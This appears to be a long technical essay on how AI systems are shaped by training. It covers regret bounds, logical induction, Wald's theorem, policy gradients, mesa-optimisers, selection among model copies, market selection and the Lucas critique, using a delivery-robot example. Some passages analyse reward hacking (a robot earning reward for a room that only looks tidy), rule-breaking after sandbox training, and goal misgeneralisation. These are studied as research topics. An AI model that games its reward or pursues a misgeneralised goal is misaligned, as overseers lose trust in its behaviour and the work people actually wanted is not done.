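| Rounds completed | Old rule's total | New rule's total | Probability of picking the new rule next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | about 10⁻⁵¹ |
| 9,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | less than one in 10 billion |
| 9,800 | 5,000 | 4,800 | 0.9% |
| 9,900 | 5,000 | 4,900 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

The agent favours the old rule in every round after the swap. It earns about 4,970 in the first half and 29 in the second. Following either rule throughout would have earned 5,000, so the agent's regret at the end is just 0.5. Its regret falls from about 30 during the second half because the old rule, the benchmark there, earns nothing. An agent that switched rules at the right moment would have earned 10,000.

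Continued learning helps only if the new conditions last. If the second phase runs for 10,000 rounds instead of 5,000, the agent switches rules halfway through it and finishes with a regret of about 30. A policy frozen at round 5,000 would keep the old rule and finish with a regret of about 5,030. The delay also grows with experience, since an agent that had spent 50,000 rounds under the old conditions would need about 50,000 more to switch.

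*Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) concludes that regret against a fixed rule is meaningful only in stationary environments, where one rule does well throughout. Tracking regret is stricter. It compares the agent with the best sequence of rules that has at most S stretches, each using a single rule. When S = 1, this is ordinary regret. In the swap case with S = 2, the agent's tracking regret is about 5,000.

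Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's Fixed Share algorithm keeps tracking regret low by adding one step to multiplicative weights. After each update, it takes a fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among the rules:

new wᵢ = (1 − α) wᵢ e^(ηrᵢ) + (α/N) Σⱼ wⱼ e^(ηrⱼ)

No rule's share of the weight can then fall below α/N. With α = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the agent in the swap case starts to favour the new rule fewer than 50 rounds after the change and earns nearly 9,900 in total. *Explore no more* (2015) adapts the algorithm to agents that see only the reward of the action they took.

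Tracking regret under Fixed Share is at most proportional to √(ST ln(NT/S)), where N is the number of rules, S the number of stretches and T the number of rounds. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound is 429 for two rules, two stretches and 10,000 rounds. With 2,000 stretches it is nearly 6,800, more than two-thirds of the total available reward, so the guarantee is weak when conditions change every few rounds.

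Adaptive regret, a related measure, is the largest regret over any unbroken run of rounds. Multiplicative weights has high adaptive regret in the swap case, where its regret over the second half alone is about 4,970. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) points out that an agent whose adaptive regret is at most R has a tracking regret of at most (C + 1)R against any sequence with C switches, because the switches divide the sequence into C + 1 stretches and each adds at most R.

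These algorithms are closely related to Bayesian updating of beliefs. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes the starting weights as a prior over rules (the probabilities assigned before any evidence) and each update as forming a posterior (the probabilities after the evidence). When the rules are forecasts, each scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, multiplicative weights with η = 1 is exactly Bayes' theorem. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that Fixed Share reduces to an ordinary Bayesian mixture when its switching rate is zero. The slow agent in the swap case therefore resembles a Bayesian who is certain that one rule is always best, while the fast one allows a small chance each round that the best rule has changed.

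Even the fast agent needs feedback from the new conditions before it can respond. None of these guarantees helps if a single mistake under those conditions is fatal, as when a robot drives into a newly opened lift shaft.

### Testing whatever promises more

Regret depends on what the agent would have earned by following other rules, with everything else unchanged. This comparison is doubtful when rewards depend on how the agent chooses. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) give an example in which someone predicts the agent's choice. If the agent takes option A with probability p, the reward is ¼ + p/2 for A and ¼ + 3p/4 for B. An agent that always takes B has no regret but earns only 0.25 a round, while one that always takes A earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have given it 1.

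The same problem can arise in games between learners. In Game 1 of Heller and Winter's example, two players who always cooperate get 9 each, but each has a regret of 0.5 a round because defecting against a cooperator would give 9.5. No-regret learners therefore end up defecting, with a payoff of 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a criterion that uses only the rewards an agent actually receives. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. A hypothesis also recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent considers some set of hypotheses, such as all those it can compute within a certain time. The criterion has two parts:

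- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation. The hypothesis must also fail these tests, in that its total reward on them falls further and further below what it promised.

The main illustration is a series of bets on digits of pi. In round t, the agent chooses between a payoff equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and a known amount xₜ. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which soon becomes infeasible. If nobody with the agent's computing power can predict the digits better than chance, it seems sensible to value the digit at ½, and so to choose it when xₜ is below ½ and the known amount when xₜ is above ½.

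The criterion leads to this policy in stages. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly xₜ. The reward always matches this promise, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round onward its estimate is at least xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. In repeated tests it earns about 0.5, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting it too. The same holds for any other promise below ½. In the long run, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of ½ and xₜ. Because the agent can't overestimate, it must also earn that much on average, which requires choosing the better option in almost every round. For example, if xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, always taking the known amount earns 0.55 on average and always taking the digit earns 0.5, but the criterion requires 0.65.

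An agent can meet the criterion by holding an auction among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the money it has. The highest bidder picks the option, pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that keep overestimating their rewards run out of money. The agent also gives every hypothesis small allowances that shrink over time but add up without limit, so that each can eventually afford to bid again. This takes slightly more computation than the hypotheses require.

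The criterion rules out a money pump that takes a fixed amount from the agent in every round forever, when the agent could have kept the money. This is because if some option in each round guarantees a reward of at least Lₜ, and the agent can efficiently identify this option and work out Lₜ, then the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of Lₜ. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. The agent can still lose money in each of its first million rounds, or go on losing forever if the losses become rare enough. For example, an agent that loses 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has lost 100 by round 10,000, which is an average of 0.01 a round, and this average keeps falling.

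The agent also learns to do at least as well as the best available lottery when it can efficiently compute the lotteries' expected rewards. It therefore comes to behave like a maximiser of expected reward in such choices, although the criterion doesn't require it to maximise anything. It maximises each round's expected reward separately, and the criterion doesn't account for how a choice affects the options in later rounds. The criterion also allows different outcomes in games. In Game 1, two agents that satisfy it can come arbitrarily close to always cooperating, but other such pairs may settle on defecting.

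### Logical induction

An earlier theory set a similar standard for beliefs. De Finetti's test requires an agent to give probability 1 to every logical truth, however hard it is to prove, because anyone who knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't can construct a bet the agent is sure to lose. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one a computer can meet.

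They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings, judged by what deduction has not yet ruled out, can rise without limit but never falls below some fixed amount. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy takes only polynomial time to compute can exploit it. (A polynomial-time strategy is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

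Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once deduction proves the statement, every share is worth $1. The trader's possible losses stop growing, while its profits rise by 50 cents a day without end, so these prices violate the criterion. If the price had been wrong for only a month, the trader's profit would have been limited and the error would not have violated the criterion.

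A logical inductor's probabilities converge to values that obey the laws of probability. It also learns patterns before it can verify them. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor learns to assign the n-th theorem a probability near 1 by day n, even if the proof takes far longer to find. If distant decimal digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that such a digit is a 7.

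Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical because it uses resources inefficiently, has poor guarantees on how fast it converges and doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities doesn't solve the last problem, because it requires probabilities for the outcomes of actions the agent doesn't take. In their own theory, partly inspired by logical induction, they therefore judge choices directly by the rewards those choices bring.

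### Wald's complete-class theorem

The standards so far compare sequences of decisions. Wald's theorem, which Yudkowsky cited in his argument about exploitation, compares whole decision rules in every possible state of the world. The agent doesn't know the state. It makes an observation and then acts according to a decision rule, which assigns an action, possibly a random one, to each observation. Dominance means the same as before, with each rule judged by its average result in each state. A rule is Bayesian for a prior over states if no other rule has a better average result across the states, weighted by that prior.

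Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that, under certain conditions, for any rule there is a Bayesian rule that does at least as well in every state. If the number of states is finite and losses are finite, every undominated rule is Bayesian for some prior. Two states are enough to see why. Each rule is then a point on a graph, and its coordinates are its average rewards in the two states. Because the agent can randomise between rules, the points fill a shape with no dents. An undominated rule lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the prior.

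*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) describes the conditions in Wald's theorems for infinitely many states as quite strong, though Wald called his conditions weak. Roughly, the sets of states and actions must be compact, which excludes a quantity that could be any real number, and losses must vary smoothly. When these conditions fail, an undominated rule may be a limit of Bayesian rules without being Bayesian itself. Suppose an agent measures an unknown quantity with a normally distributed error of variance 1 and uses the reading, x, as its estimate. No other rule has a smaller average squared error in every state, but the agent's rule isn't Bayesian for any prior. An agent whose prior is normal with mean 0 and variance K would estimate Kx/(K + 1). This is half the reading when K = 1 and 99% of it when K = 99, and it approaches the full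 reading as K grows.

The training distribution can act as a trained policy's prior. If no other policy would earn a higher average reward in training, the policy maximises expected reward under a prior equal to the training frequencies, however it computes its actions. A route follower can therefore be Bayesian in Wald's sense without having any beliefs, and expected-utility maximisation and adaptive rule-following describe the same behaviour within the training distribution.

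But the description is informative only about states to which the prior gives some weight. The delivery robot's charger is always in the same place during training. Suppose the robot could follow any of these rules, with the following chances of reaching the charger:

| Rule | Charger in its usual place | Charger moved |
|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor, and search if the charger isn't there | 0.95 | 0.60 |
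| Take the corridor, and stop at the end whatever is there | 0.95 | 0 |
| Search the building from the start | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the prior gives probability 1 to the charger being in its usual place, both corridor rules are Bayesian, because they tie at 0.95. Yet the rule that searches for a missing charger dominates the one that stops. Duanmu and Roy note that, with finitely many states, a Bayesian rule is undominated if its prior gives every state positive probability. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) proves a general version, in which a rule is undominated if and only if it is Bayesian for a prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal weight, meaning one that is positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

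That much weight is enough for the theorem, but training can favour one rule over the other only if the charger actually moves on some trips. If it moved on one trip in 1,000, searching for it would raise the robot's average reward by 0.0006 a trip, which a long enough training run could detect. If it never moved, both rules would earn the same reward on every trip, and the robot could learn either.

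## What training by reward and selection favour

When two rules earn a robot the same reward, the one it learns depends on how the training procedure changes the network in response to rewards and on which versions of the network its developers keep.

### One policy-gradient step

Policy-gradient methods are a widely used family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The simplest, REINFORCE, tries an action a in state s, observes the reward r, and changes the network's weights θ:

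θ ← θ + η r ∇ log π(a | s)

The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of the action just taken, and η is the learning rate.

Suppose a robot at a junction has a score for going left and a score for going right. It goes left with probability

π(left) = e^(left score) / (e^(left score) + e^(right score)).

Both scores start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The robot goes left and earns a reward of 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the left score and −0.5 for the right score. With η = 0.1, the scores become 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of going left rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 0.525. A second rewarded left turn would raise it to about 0.549. If the reward had been 0, the scores and probabilities would have stayed the same.

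Reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier, so the update strengthens whatever computation produced the action, whether or not the network represents, predicts or prefers reward.

In a neural network, the same weights produce actions in many situations, so an update also changes behaviour in situations the robot has never met. Suppose the robot's camera sends one signal, c, for the charger and another, d, for the blue door. The robot drives on with probability

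1 / (1 + e^(−(w_c c + w_d d))),

and otherwise turns away and earns nothing. Both weights start at 0, and in training both signals are always 1. Each rewarded step then raises the two weights equally. Once their sum reaches 5, the robot drives on with probability 0.993. It would drive on with probability 0.92 if it saw either the charger or the door alone.

Now suppose the door fills much of the picture, so that its signal is 3. Each weight changes in proportion to its signal, so the door's weight grows three times as fast as the charger's. When the total again reaches 5, the weights are 0.5 for the charger and 1.5 for the door. The robot behaves as before in training, but it would drive on with probability 0.62 for the charger alone and 0.99 for the door alone. The same rewards produced different behaviour outside training because the network's inputs were scaled differently.

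### Reward as reinforcement

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward need not become a trained system's goal. He was considering policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, in which reward strengthens the computations that led to it. For example, if someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. The robot may already aim to clear rubbish by the time it works out what the button does. It then has a reason not to press the button itself, because it can predict that doing so would reinforce button-pressing and leave the rubbish on the floor.

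Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that the proofs require far more exploration than a real robot can do. A robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If the robot never pressed the reward button during training, no update has strengthened pressing it.

He also argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that occurs with it, such as the blue door in the delivery robot's building. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people have that as their goal.

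Turner therefore argues that designers should ask which computations a reward will strengthen, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises his objection to the common plan of capturing what people want in a training objective, training on it, and making the AI care only about that objective. He argues that each step adds a needless difficulty or assumption.

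Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, replied that reward-seeking has an advantage in capable systems. A system that understands its situation well will tend to score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. For example, the person at the button might reward a room that only looks tidy, and a robot that aims at the button press can exploit this mistake to earn more reward than one that aims at tidiness. Gradient descent should therefore tend to favour the first robot over time. Limited exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion almost perfectly in practice.

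Turner accepts that reward can become a goal in some conditions. A system trained on many unrelated tasks might learn to think about reward because reward is what the tasks have in common. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked the effect of pretraining on text. A language model can already produce thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training may strengthen them from the start. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

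### Networks that learn to search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, also distinguish the reward that shapes a network from anything the network pursues. They ask when training will produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching, and the route follower also reaches the charger without searching.

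Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimiser a mesa-optimiser. Programmers specify the reward, but training determines the objective that the network's search uses. That objective may be any that produced good results in training, so either the door maximiser or the charge maximiser could result.

Their main reason to expect learned search is that it copes with variety. Suppose training can apply a total of P units of optimisation to N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. It can tune the network's responses directly, which divides the effort N ways. Or it can spend f(x) units on building a search procedure that contributes x units in whatever situation the network meets. The total for each situation is

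(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, suppose P is 10,000 units and building each unit of search takes 100 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone provides 1,000 units for each kind, and search alone provides 100. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone provides only 10 units for each kind, while search alone still provides 100.

Hubinger and colleagues list other conditions that should make learned search more or less likely:

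| Condition | Learned search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure towards short descriptions | More likely | A method for solving any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze |
| Large networks with memory | More likely | They have room for a search procedure and can store intermediate results |
| Humans to predict | More likely | A network that models human planning can reuse the same machinery to plan |
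| Simple tasks | Less likely | A few fixed rules play perfect tic-tac-toe |
| Penalties on computing time | Less likely | Using a stored response is quicker than searching |
| No gradual path to search | Less likely | Gradient descent needs partly built versions to earn more than what they replace |

These are hypotheses, and the model behind the first argument is deliberately crude. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, an assumption they say needs more work. Researchers have since looked for planning inside trained networks, and a later section describes their findings.

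One of Hubinger's co-authors replied to Turner that their paper already implied his basic point, and the two accounts agree that high reward in training doesn't make reward the system's goal. But Turner emphasises a collection of habits that different contexts trigger, while Hubinger and colleagues emphasise a search guided by one objective. Turner suspects that the key factor is how much of a system's computation is search when it acts.

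A system can also combine maximisation with rule-following. In a discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a commenter pointed out that Go programs like AlphaGo use learned heuristics to guide a tree search, then train the heuristics on the search's results. The commenter regards the search as maximising reward directly. Turner doubts that this kind of search pursues reward. The search scores positions with a network's estimates, which can be wrong in unfamiliar positions.

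### Selection among copies

Developers can also train by selection, running many copies of a system, copying the successful ones and dropping the rest. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this process by adapting an evolutionary model from *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011). The earlier paper used the model to explain why animals and people sometimes randomise between a better and a worse option.

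In the model, a lineage is a population of copies that share one policy. In each generation, every copy chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose the rewarded action leave m copies each in the next generation, and the others leave none.

Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. A copy that always chooses the task has an 80% chance of reward, the highest possible. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage dies in the first conduct generation, which is on average the fifth. If 80% of the copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, a copy's average chance of reward is only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but some copies survive in either kind of generation.

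Let p be the frequency with which the environment rewards the task, and let f be the share of copies that choose it. The lineage grows by a factor of mf in a task generation and m(1 − f) in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

G(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The slope of G is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = p. Members of the fastest-growing lineage therefore choose each action as often as the environment rewards it, a pattern called probability matching. The table gives the results when m = 2.

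| Share choosing the task | A copy's chance of reward | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Extinct at the first conduct generation |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.16 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |

After 100 generations, the matching lineage is typically about 85 times as large as the one with 90% on the task.

Always choosing the task maximises the expected number of copies, which grows by a factor of 1.6 a generation, compared with 1.36 for matching. But after 10 generations, this expectation comes entirely from the 11% of possible histories with no conduct generation. The lineage has grown 1,024-fold in those histories and is extinct in all the others.

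A lineage whose members use matching behaves like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of the lineage's growth factor, although the members don't maximise their own expected reward. Someone who tested a single copy could therefore conclude that it was irrational, even though its behaviour can be described as optimal for the whole lineage.

### When copies don't share the risk

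Matching is best only because every copy faces the same outcome. If different users judged different copies independently, a large lineage would grow by m[0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)] in every generation, and it would grow fastest if every copy chose the task. Brennan and colleagues also work out the intermediate cases, where copies share an outcome in some generations and get separate outcomes in others.

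| Chance that a generation's outcome is common to all copies | Best share choosing the task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 1/2 | 88% |
| 1/10 | 97% |
| 0 | 100% |

The result also depends on how harsh selection is. If copies that wrongly choose the task still leave 10% of the usual number of descendants, the best share of copies choosing the task rises from 80% to 89%. If they leave 20% or more, the lineage does best when every copy chooses the task. Developers who discard copies less strictly, or for different reasons, could therefore select for quite different behaviour even with the same reward frequencies.

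### Fixed weights and learned trade-offs

Reward frequencies usually vary with the situation. An assistant might receive a request to share a document, for instance. Urgency raises the stakes of the task, u_T, and sensitive contents raise the stakes of conduct, u_C. Brennan and colleagues compare three policies for such cases:

- The task-only policy always completes the task.
- The fixed linear policy chooses the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C))), where the designer sets the weights θ_T and θ_C in advance.
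- The learned policy keeps a count for each situation. If the environment has rewarded the task in k of n encounters, the policy chooses the task with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The fixed linear policy resembles a noisy maximiser with two fixed goals. The learned policy is an adaptive rule follower that learns by counting.

Brennan and colleagues simulated a task-only policy, a fixed linear policy and a learned policy in an environment with 144 situations, where humans supply the rewards and never reward the task in the 60 situations with the highest conduct stakes. The task-only lineage lasted 1.6 generations on average. For the other two, they measured growth regret, the shortfall from the best possible growth rate. With the best-fitting weights, the fixed linear policy had a regret of 0.074, so it fell about 7% further behind the ideal lineage in each generation. The learned policy's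 regret was 0.005 after 20,000 generations.

The fixed weights fail because large enough task stakes can outweigh the rule. When the conduct stakes are 2.5, humans never reward the task, but the fixed-weight policy is more likely than not to choose it once the task stakes exceed 3.4. The learned policy responds only to how often humans have rewarded the task in that situation, so raising the task stakes has no effect on it.

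This doesn't show that adaptive rules are generally better than goals. A utility function could give the rule absolute priority, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that objectives with a single score need not be linear. The learned policy also took about 1,260 generations to overtake the fixed linear one. In one simulated run, it was still more likely to break the rule in 20 of the 60 situations after 20,000 generations.

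A population can follow the counting rule even if none of its members learns anything. Suppose it starts with many lineages, whose fixed shares on the task are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After 10 generations, 8 of which reward the task, the lineages that fit these outcomes best have grown most. The population's average share on the task is now 9/12, the same share the learned policy would choose. As with multiplicative weights, this amounts to Bayesian updating, here with each lineage's size as the weight on a hypothesis.

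### Moving between environments

Developers may later train the same agent in a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer rewards only completed tasks. Suppose that humans have rewarded conduct in all of the learned policy's n_H encounters with a situation. After n further encounters in the sandbox, it chooses the task with probability

(n + 1)/(n + n_H + 2).

| Encounters with humans | Sandbox encounters until the policy chooses the task half the time | Sandbox encounters until a first violation is more likely than not |
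|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column assumes that an evaluator checks one copy at each encounter. As with multiplicative weights, the reversal takes about as many encounters as the earlier experience did. The first violation comes much sooner, and a hundred times as much experience with humans delays it less than tenfold. It comes sooner still with many copies in use.

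A learner that moves 10% of the way towards the latest outcome each time loses almost all of this protection. However long it has spent with humans, 7 sandbox encounters reverse its behaviour, but it recovers just as fast when it returns to humans. The counting policy is slow to change in both directions, so an agent that starts in the sandbox needs about as many encounters with humans as it had in the sandbox to unlearn what it learned there. The fixed linear policy doesn't change in either environment.

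A designer could instead build in a prohibition, which no later training can erode. But selection in the model is all-or-nothing, so if the prohibition is mistaken and humans reward the task in 5% of encounters, the lineage dies out after 20 encounters on average.

### What small networks learned

Policy-gradient training and selection among copies can favour different behaviour even when the rewards are identical. Brennan and colleagues showed this by training small neural networks in the same 144 situations. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and chose each action with its predicted probability. Others learned through REINFORCE to repeat their own rewarded actions. The researchers trained each type both on the latest observation only and with full replay, which draws training examples from the network's whole history.

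| Network | Growth regret after 20,000 generations |
|---|---|
| Prediction, full replay | 0.0011 |
| Prediction, latest observation only | 0.13 |
| REINFORCE, full replay | 1.1 |
| REINFORCE, latest observation only | 1.3 |

The prediction network with full replay closely matched the reward frequencies. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always taking the action more likely to be rewarded, which is best for a single copy but, under the model's assumptions, ruinous for a lineage. Uncertain rewards alone therefore don't make training by reward produce probability matching.

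The networks also behaved differently outside their training range. At task stakes of 3, the highest in training, and conduct stakes of 2.5, the REINFORCE networks always followed the rule. When task stakes rose to 6, they broke it by choosing the task with probability 0.69 with full replay and 0.83 without. The two prediction networks stayed below 0.1. When the experimenters gave another prediction network an extra input marking the situations where humans never reward the task, the probability rose to 0.43, even though the input should have made the rule easier to recognise.

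After the move to the sandbox, networks with full replay followed the rule more often than those without replay. After 21 sandbox encounters per situation, the prediction network with full replay broke the rule with probability 0.12, close to the counting policy's 0.13. Without replay, the prediction networks broke it with probability above 0.97 after fewer than 4 encounters. The REINFORCE network without replay always broke it after 10 encounters, while the one with full replay continued to follow it.

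These results show that the training target and whether old data is kept can change what a network learns from the same rewards. They are averages over five runs of very small networks in an artificial environment, so they don't establish how large language models behave.

### Which traders survive in a market

Markets also select among decision makers by moving wealth from some to others. Winter questioned whether such selection leaves firms with good rules for new conditions, and other economists have asked whether it favours expected-utility maximisers. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, point out that a trader can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still have entirely wrong beliefs. The question is therefore whether markets favour maximisers with accurate beliefs.

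Suppose each day has an independent 80% chance of rain, and two traders buy claims on each day's weather. Both save the same fraction of their wealth, and both have logarithmic utility, which leads them to divide their money between the claims in proportion to their beliefs. One correctly believes the chance of rain is 0.8, and the other believes it is 0.6. The accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.8/0.6 on a rainy day and by 0.2/0.4 on a dry day. The average natural logarithm of these factors is 0.092, so after 100 days the accurate trader's relative wealth has typically grown more than 9,000-fold.

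Some maximisers, however, don't survive selection even with accurate beliefs. A trader who maximises expected wealth may bet everything on rain and lose it all on the first dry day, just as the task-only lineage dies in its first conduct generation. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that markets select for growth in a trader's share of total wealth. A rational trader whose investments don't maximise this growth can lose to someone following a rule that no rational trader would use. They also describe Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's result that firms maximising the expected value of their dividends keep only limited reserves, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts them.

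Under stronger conditions, attitudes to risk stop mattering, and only beliefs and patience determine which traders survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows this for complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future. The traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy, and avoid any plan that might leave them with nothing to consume. One can keep a running product for each trader, multiplying it each day by the trader's discount factor and by the probability the trader gave to that day's weather. The trader whose product shrinks most slowly survives.

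Patience can therefore make up for bad forecasts. If the accurate trader has a daily discount factor of 0.90 and the trader with wrong beliefs has one of 0.99, their products are typically multiplied by 0.546 and 0.548 each day, respectively. The second product shrinks more slowly, so the trader with wrong beliefs survives and the accurate one eventually loses almost everything.

In incomplete markets, where some of these claims don't exist, accurate traders can lose even if everyone is equally patient. For example, over-optimistic traders may bid up the price of an asset until accurate traders prefer to consume more now and save less. This is optimal for the accurate traders, but it gradually shifts the economy's wealth to the optimists. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies a drawback of selecting the single most accurate trader. If the true chance of rain is 0.8, and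 one trader puts it at 0.7 and another at 0.9, their average is exactly right, and the market loses this benefit when one of them disappears.

Among equally patient traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, complete markets favour those who considered fewer possibilities, provided the truth was among them. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth. One is certain that the chance of rain is 0.8, while the other initially treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely and learns from the weather. After 100 days, 80 of them rainy, the certain trader, who can't adapt, is about 10 times as rich as the learner. If the climate then changes and 16 of the next 20 days are dry, the learner becomes about three times as rich as the certain trader.

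## What each model predicts when the environment changes

Governments often change the conditions that households and firms have adapted to, and ask economists to forecast the results. In the 1970s economists usually estimated how people had responded to income, taxes and prices in the past, then assumed they would respond the same way under a new policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that this assumption contradicts economic theory. If people choose the best response to the current policy, a new policy changes which response is best, and the estimated relationships change with it.

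### The Lucas critique

Suppose a household has ten years left, can borrow freely, and neither pays nor earns interest. It knows what income to expect and prefers to spend the same amount each year. A permanent raise of 100 a year adds 1,000 to its remaining income, so it spends 100 more every year. If its income has only changed through permanent raises, an economist studying its accounts will find that its spending always rises by exactly as much as its income.

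The government then makes a single payment of 100.

| Household | After a permanent raise of 100 a year | After a single payment of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises utility | Spends 100 more every year | Spends 10 more every year |
| Follows the rule "spend extra income when it arrives" | Spends 100 more every year | Spends 100 more in the first year, then nothing |

The economist's rule predicts extra spending of 100 in the first year. This is ten times too high if the household works out a new plan, and right if it follows the rule. The old accounts are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which forecast is right.

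One of Lucas's examples was the investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their taxes. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effects by assuming that firms treat every tax change as permanent. But a temporary credit also gives firms a reason to buy equipment early. Lucas considered a credit that typically lasts one year and then is absent for five. Using a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, he calculated that it would raise firms' desired stock of equipment by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. He expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

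Lucas accepted that the economic models of his day made good short-term forecasts, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent errors. But he denied that this success was evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new economic policy. A trained AI policy's high score on its training distribution is similarly weak evidence about what it will do elsewhere.

The Lucas critique predicts a new response only if people understand the new policy. Lucas thought that when a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people notice gradually and outsiders can't forecast how they will react. The critique also assumes that people re-optimise, but in 1986 he described decision rules as the product of slow adaptation, which would allow old rules to persist for a while.

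### Three robots in a changed building

The delivery robot's three policies also act alike in training, where they all take the corridor to the charger beside the blue door. Suppose both maximisers learn of any change before they set off, and each assigns a very small negative utility to driving. The owner tries three changes, one at a time.

| Change | Charge maximiser | Door maximiser | Route follower |
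|---|---|---|---|
| A locked gate blocks the corridor | Heads for the charger through the canteen | Heads for the door through the canteen | Stops at the gate |
| The charger moves to a workshop beside the loading bay | Drives to the workshop | Drives to the blue door | Drives to the blue door |
| The robot starts with a full battery | Stays in the loading bay | Drives to the blue door | Drives to the blue door |

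When the battery is full, a trip has no value to the charge maximiser because it can't lead to a charge. Ending the reward for charging would not affect any of the three if their weights are frozen, because reward shaped those weights during training. The charge maximiser's utility function would still assign 1 to a charge.

If the robot drives to the blue door after the charger has moved, the owner knows that it isn't a well-informed charge maximiser but can't tell whether it is pursuing the door or following a route. Both policies reach the door with probability 0.95, so an owner who thought them equally likely before the trip should still think so after any number of such trips.

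When the gate is locked, the door maximiser turns towards the canteen and the route follower doesn't, so the test distinguishes those two. It can't distinguish the two maximisers, because both head for the same place. If the owner both locks the gate and moves the charger, one trip identifies the policy: the charge maximiser goes to the workshop, the door maximiser takes the canteen route to the door, and the route follower stops at the gate.

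The distinction matters because the route follower merely fails, while the door maximiser overcomes obstacles to reach something its owner doesn't want. The maximiser's behaviour is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers have looked for it in reinforcement-learning agents.

A detour is good evidence of maximising only if the obstacle is new. If the owner sometimes locked the gate during training, a rule follower could have learned to go through the canteen whenever it meets a locked gate. A broader rule, such as "when the way ahead is shut, take the next opening", would work for many obstacles. The owner can test for such rules by making the next opening a dead end, or by creating a short cut. A maximiser that knows about the short cut takes it even though its usual route still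 works.

### Outcome devaluation

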